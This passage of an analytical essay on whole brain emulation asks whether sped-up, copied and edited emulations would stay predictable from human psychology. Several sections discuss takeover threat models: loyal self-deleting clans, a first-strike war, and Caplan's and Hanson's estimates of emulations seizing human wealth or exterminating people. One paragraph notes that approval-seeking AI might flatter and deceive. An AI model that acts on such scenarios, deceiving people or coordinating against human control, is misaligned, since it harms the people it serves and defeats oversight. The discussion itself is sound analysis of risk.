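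Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that falls as a system becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches a faithful copy. An inexact emulation could therefore be near the bottom of the curve if its errors damaged the person's conscience but left her skills intact.

Bostrom concludes that it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch, even if emulation is safer, because work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first. Eth would still prefer emulations to come first. He thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could screen them for antisocial tendencies, and that capable, ethical emulations could help people design other AI safely. Screening would work best for faults that also occur in people, but a copying error might produce a fault that no psychiatrist had seen.

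Eth therefore wants faster progress on the tiny probes, which he thinks emulation needs more than neuromorphic AI does. He admits they would also help neuromorphic AI overtake AI designed from scratch. But he expects neuromorphic AI and emulation to arrive close together, so a small speedup would be more likely to change the order of those two. His argument assumes that emulation has a realistic chance of coming first. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s and emulation takes until the next century, as the forecasts described earlier suggest, better probes are unlikely to change which comes first.

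Human psychology might still help to predict neuromorphic AI. If a system reproduced most of the brain's essential computations, it might need something like the human drives for company and approval to become intelligent at all. Engineers could then expect some familiar behaviour and use those drives to encourage friendliness. This is plausible if the system shares much of human motivation, but much less so if it borrows only the brain's methods for vision or memory. A strong desire for approval could also lead to flattery and deceit, as it does in people. Forecasters would have no original person whose past behaviour could help them judge whether friendliness or deceit was more likely.

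### Comparing a copy with its original

Brain emulation has no agreed test of fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to check how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

People vary from day to day, so a fair test would ask whether the copy differs from the original by more than the original differs from herself. Suppose the lawyer's daily scores on a type of task have a standard deviation of s. If she works for n days and fresh copies of her work for m days in total, chance alone would typically make their averages differ by about

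s√(1/n + 1/m).

The employer could run 10,000 copies for a day each, which would make 1/m negligible. If s is 1, the original would still have to work for 100 days to bring the typical error down to 0.1. A true difference of 0.2 would then be just large enough to detect. Running the copies faster would not shorten those 100 days.

If the scan destroys the brain, the original has to complete her part beforehand. The employer would need to record her when she was rested, after a week of short nights, and during a hostile negotiation. She should also learn an area of law that is new to her. The copy would then face the same conditions with new tasks of equal difficulty, so remembering the answers would not help.

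The pattern of her scores would matter as much as the average. Her accuracy should fall at the same rate as the original's during a long day, and she should need about as many examples to learn a new rule. The fly experiments are also a reason to test what she learns from criticism. If a supervisor criticises her for missing tax clauses, she should check tax clauses more carefully without becoming afraid of contracts in general. A copy that failed these tests might still score within the range of other human lawyers, and research on people would then still be useful for predicting her behaviour.

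These tests would last only months. To look for slower drift, the employer could let a copy live for ten subjective years and compare how she changes with how other people her age change. The comparison might reveal a copy who became extremely suspicious, but it could not distinguish the effects of a small copying error from the ordinary changes of middle age.

If the scan left the original person alive, researchers could compare her directly with the copy. At 1,000 times human speed, the copy would live through ten years in less than four days, but the original would take the full ten years. Employers would probably put many copies to work long before the comparison was complete.

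## Whether emulations would stay like people once sped up, copied and edited

Even if the emulated lawyer passed every test of fidelity on her first day, her life from then on would be unlike any person's. She could meet copies of herself, use any virtual body she liked, and work for longer than anyone has lived. Her owner could edit her, and her clan could train her to put its interests before her own. Any of these might gradually make research on people a poor guide to what she would do.

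### Copies of oneself

Identical twins are the closest human comparison to copied emulations. When twins grow up together, their scores on personality questionnaires typically have a correlation of about 0.5. If two people's scores have a correlation of r, the typical difference between them is √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations, which is 1 for these twins and 1.4 for two strangers. So people with the same genes and the same parents differ about 70 per cent as much as strangers do.

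Copies would start much closer together, because they share every memory up to the moment of copying. Suppose that chance events move each copy's score on some trait by about 0.1√t standard deviations over t years. Two copies would then differ by about 0.1√(2t). After 50 subjective years, the difference would reach 1 standard deviation, the same as for the twins. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that point in 18 days. The lawyer's own record would by then be a weaker guide to any particular copy, but surveys of people would still apply, because the copies would still be within the ordinary human range.

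We can't learn from research on twins how it feels to meet a copy of oneself in middle age, because twins have known each other since birth and have separate memories. A thousand copies of a married woman would all remember marrying the same man. They might comfort one another or compete for him, and nobody has observed anything close to that situation.

Speed would also cut the lawyer off from people she knew. A ten-minute call with her husband, if he was still an ordinary human, would take nearly a week of her time. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. The lawyer would live through 520 days in her first twelve and a half hours of clock time. Some of the men slept badly or reported low moods, and others showed little sign of distress. This is mildly encouraging, but the organisers had picked healthy volunteers who knew when the doors would open.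 The lawyer would have no date for going home, though she would have more company than the men did, since other emulations could run at her speed.

### Minds that stop adapting

Hanson expects emulations to slow down and retire after about 100 subjective years of work, according to a summary published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. His post *Why Does Software Rot?* states a hypothesis he also used in *The Age of Em*, that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offers the open-source software that runs the internet, such as the web server Apache, as a counterexample. This is stronger evidence against Hanson's claim about software than against his claim about emulations, because nobody can read and rewrite a brain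 the way programmers can read and rewrite Apache's code.

Research on ageing gives him some support. According to a December 2025 research report quoted in the Pagosa Daily Post's *The Case for Peak Intelligence*, fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems with little help from prior learning, peaks near age 20 and then declines. Career success tends to peak between 55 and 60. Other abilities change with age in different ways. The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined findings on age from ten published studies of traits such as moral reasoning and cognitive flexibility, because no single ability shows when people function best, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity.

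In people, brain cells age while experience accumulates. An emulation would gain the experience, but its simulated cells would age only if the modellers made them. If ageing cells cause most of the decline, the lawyer might stay flexible for much longer than a century. If experience causes it, she might become rigid about when Hanson expects, or sooner. Data on people can't show which is the cause, because nobody has gained a century of adult experience without also growing old.

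A rigid mind would be easier to predict in a familiar job. The lawyer would check her ten-thousandth lease much as she checked the one before. She would be more likely to fail in a new job, and it would be harder to foresee how.

### Editing for profit

Scott Alexander expects owners to change emulations far more than circumstances would. In passages of his review that Hanson quotes, he describes edits that greatly reduce sexual desire, then the equivalent of stimulant drugs, and finally emulations "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", which he thinks would not fall in love. Psychology would be little help in predicting how such workers would behave.

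Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful human traits are. They arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so an owner would do better to repair and reuse them than to discard most of them. Love and sex, for example, help people form and keep relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, who writes long analyses on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, is the kind of worker that employers would copy "pretty much just as he is". This is a good argument against removing most human traits, but a weaker one for keeping any particular trait, since something that helped a forager raise children may not help an emulation check contracts. Hanson accepts that the most competitive minds would differ from ours, and he offers no assurances about the long term.

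Hanson (2016) also doubts that owners would know what to change. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, he compares the brain to decades-old financial programs that survive only as object code, the version a machine runs, without the source code that programmers wrote. Even someone with dozens of these programs would find it very hard to work out a general financial system from them. Rafal Smigrodzki, debating him on a mailing list, answered that emulations would not be much like today's software and that such analogies are tricky.

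Owners might find useful edits by trial and error, without understanding the brain. Tom West, a reader of Caplan's review, suggested keeping an emulation's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed without harming the rest. West agreed, but pointed out that emulation would supply endless minds to experiment on. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, describes some possible experiments. Engineers could make any neuron fire at any moment, or alter what an emulation finds pleasant by changing the number of receptors on a cell. The opening contributor concludes that employers would quickly turn emulations into neuromorphic workers. The discussion is convincing about what employers would want, but the contributor admits to having only an instinct that such experiments would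 lead to better designs.

Whether emulations would stay like people depends heavily on how rare useful edits are. Suppose one random change in 10,000 cuts the cost of running an emulation by 10 per cent without harming its work, and each change takes 100 subjective hours to test. Finding a useful one would take about a million subjective hours of testing. A firm with a million emulations would recover the cost of the search in ten subjective hours. If only one change in ten billion were useful, recovering the cost would take more than 1,100 subjective years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Hanson allows for edits that at most double an emulation's IQ before further effort brings little gain.

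A profitable edit could spread very quickly. A reader of Hanson's blog imagines an edited emulation that does the same work with 10 per cent less computing power and pays 5 per cent of its wages to the researchers who designed the edit. If an unedited worker needs a wage of 1 to cover its running costs, the edited one can accept about 0.95 and still pay for its licence, so its copies take over the industry. Short-lived copies would make this quicker. A firm that loads a new workforce from a saved file every subjective morning could edit the file once and change every worker within a subjective day, or 86 seconds at 1,000 times human speed.

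The reader is probably right about how fast an edit would spread, but a profitable edit need not make an emulation less human. An edit that let the same brain model run on less hardware might not change the lawyer's character, though one that removed her interest in anything but contracts would. Rapid spread also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a 100-hour test would miss harm that took a year to appear, and by then the whole industry might be using the edit.

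### An emulation that never sleeps

An edit that removed the need for sleep would contradict one of Hanson's forecasts. Its value would depend on how the firm used its workers. The lawyer on the 12-hour schedule needs 2.4 hours of running time for each hour of work. Working through the eight hours she now sleeps on working days would cut that by 40 per cent, to about 1.5. But for Hanson's plumber, who splits into a thousand copies each morning, one copy's sleep is only 0.4 per cent of total running time. Firms that relied on short-lived copies would have little reason to look for the edit.

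Removing the lawyer's need for sleep would make her memory, mood and learning harder to forecast, as well as her sleep. If sleep also rebalances the brain's synapses, the edit would have to do that job in some other way. Nobody has studied people who go for years without sleeping, so research on humans would be an uncertain guide to her. Some of her limits would remain. She would probably read no faster, and she might still get bored and want her evenings free.

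### The clan as one organism

Even if nobody edited emulations, the way clans organised themselves could make human psychology less useful for predicting how emulations behave. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A clan could create one by testing copies in staged situations until it found a reliably loyal one, then making all its workers from that file. Each worker would agree to be deleted after a short time, before experience could change its values. The clan could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and use the best result as the template for the next generation.

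Shulman thinks even a fairly selfish founder might encourage this, because if she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will want them to care equally about each other. Competition would then favour the clans that took it furthest. When wages barely cover running costs, workers who accept deletion can outcompete workers who would rather escape, so he expects superorganisms to make up most of an unregulated population. A country that banned them might soon fall behind one that did not.

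He uses a war between two powers to show how differently such a group would behave. Either power can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. A forecaster could rely on people who value their own lives to fear a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions, since it could reload the copies onto new hardware. If its hardware doubled every month after the war, it would be back to full size in about 100 days. Each soldier might share the lawyer's memories, temper and taste in music, but a forecaster would need to know the clan's aims to predict whether it would attack.

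Psychology would still help forecast each member's work. The copies would read at the lawyer's pace and make the same kinds of mistakes she does. Frequent resets would make them more predictable, because each copy would start from a state the clan had already tested.

Hanson, writing at Overcoming Bias, doubts that shared values would extend so far. Species and organisations achieve more loyalty on small scales than on large ones. A team, for example, shares more values than a nation. He thinks values may be difficult to separate from the rest of a mind, which would make differences in them hard to detect and remove. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce their mental agility. Contracts and property rights could provide most of the same gains, and a clan would need them anyway to protect itself from other clans. One reader points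 out that copies of a psychopath would share the same values but still not sacrifice themselves for one another.

These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would absorb the world. They are less persuasive against a clan of a million copies that restarts every day from a saved version of a loyal emulation, because its members have little time to grow apart. Hanson himself accepts that workers copied from the same intensely trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than other workers.

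### Predictable but dangerous

Predictable emulations would not necessarily be safe. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory, and regularly reset the inspectors so that they don't change sides or keep secrets. The same reliability could support a permanent dictatorship. Caplan, in a short assessment at Econlib, thinks that people would stay in charge of robot-like emulations, but that human-like ones, because they are like us, would probably do "terrible things" to the first humans who lived alongside them.

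Hanson hopes that ordinary people would become the retirees of the new economy. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone uses, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. Caplan objects that many generations of emulations would pass in a single human year. If each generation independently has a probability p of seizing human wealth, the chance that at least one of n generations does so is

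1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.5 per cent and n at 100, the risk over the year is 39 per cent, which matches Caplan's figure of around 40. The risk is this high even though each new generation would have a 99.5 per cent chance of leaving people alone. If p were 0.05 per cent, the yearly risk would be only about 5 per cent.

Caplan doesn't state the number of generations, but his two percentages imply about 100. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, so each generation would last only about ten subjective years. If generations lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40, and the total risk would be 18 per cent.

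The risks from each generation probably would not be independent either. The generations would share laws, computers and often the same saved files, so if one had no wish to seize human wealth, the next might well have none either. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the emulations' institutions are sound and the risk is zero, and a 10 per cent chance that they are bad and the risk is 5 per cent per generation. The first generation still poses a risk of 0.5 per cent, but the total over 100 generations is about 10 per cent, rather than the 39 per cent it would be if the risks were independent. Caplan expects the risk to grow, because emulations would develop an identity and social network separate from ours. If it began at 0.5 per cent and grew by a fiftieth each generation, the total over 100 generations would be about 79 per cent.

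In an exchange at Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that Caplan had mistaken "a reasonable hope" for a promise of safety. He said he could offer few guarantees and could say little about what would happen after the one- or two-year era he described. Caplan answered that his calculation concerned the first year and asked what was wrong with it, but Hanson's reply doesn't point out an error.

After their debate that October, Caplan reported at Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant to say "at most, not at least", and wasn't sure what he had actually said. A total risk of 30 per cent over 100 independent generations is 0.36 per cent per generation, so Hanson's upper limit is not far below Caplan's figure, although extermination is a worse outcome than the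 loss of wealth. Neither man derived his figure from data.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Caplan's formula also implies slower change at lower speeds. At ten times human speed, one ten-year generation would pass in a calendar year, compared with 100 generations at 1,000 times human speed. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. Hanson's forecasts also assume poor understanding of the brain, because it would limit editing.

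Computer security also matters, and it does not depend on how closely an emulation resembles its original. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it. A clan that could steal computing time could multiply without earning wages, so the economic limits that Hanson relies on would not restrain it. Publishing the technology openly would probably make it safer if the computers were secure, but might be more dangerous if they were deeply insecure.

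### How long the human record would last

Short-lived copies would stay predictable the longest, because they never grow noticeably older than the file they were copied from. The firm could keep using research on people of that age for as long as it used the file, and the file's training would go out of date before its psychology did.

An emulation that kept running would eventually pass the ages at which people have been studied. There is little research on people working past 80. If the lawyer began at 45 and ran at 1,000 times human speed, she would reach a subjective age of 80 in about 13 days and 122, the greatest age anyone is known to have reached, in about four weeks. At 100 times human speed, she would reach 122 in about nine months.

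A whole population might remain recognisable for longer, because new emulations would keep starting from scans of humans, much as each human generation starts again from birth. Caplan says that ancient Roman historians make at least as much sense to him as modern ones, and he thinks human nature is largely constant. If he is right, people have remained understandable through some 2,000 years of cultural change. At the speed Hanson considers typical, emulations would experience 2,000 subjective years in two calendar years, which is about as long as he expects their era to last. General forecasts about families, ambition or fatigue could therefore hold throughout the era, provided that owners made few edits.

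Frequent editing could shorten this to weeks. Suppose each edit takes two subjective years to develop and makes workers 0.2 standard deviations more obedient. After 20 edits, the average worker would be more obedient than all but about one in 30,000 people today. At 1,000 times human speed, those edits would take about 15 days. If each edit raised or lowered obedience at random, the total change would typically be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is well within the ordinary human range.

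Emulations' own work could also end the period. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, calls emulation "not a stable state" because emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than human researchers could. She also warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Hanson expects many subjective centuries to pass before anyone builds AI from scratch, but at 1,000 times human speed, five subjective centuries would take only six months.

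These estimates assume speeds and rates of editing that nobody has measured. A firm that kept the lawyer's original file could measure directly how much she had changed. It could give an unedited copy and her latest successor the same merger agreement and the same chance to cheat, then see whether they still behaved like the same person.
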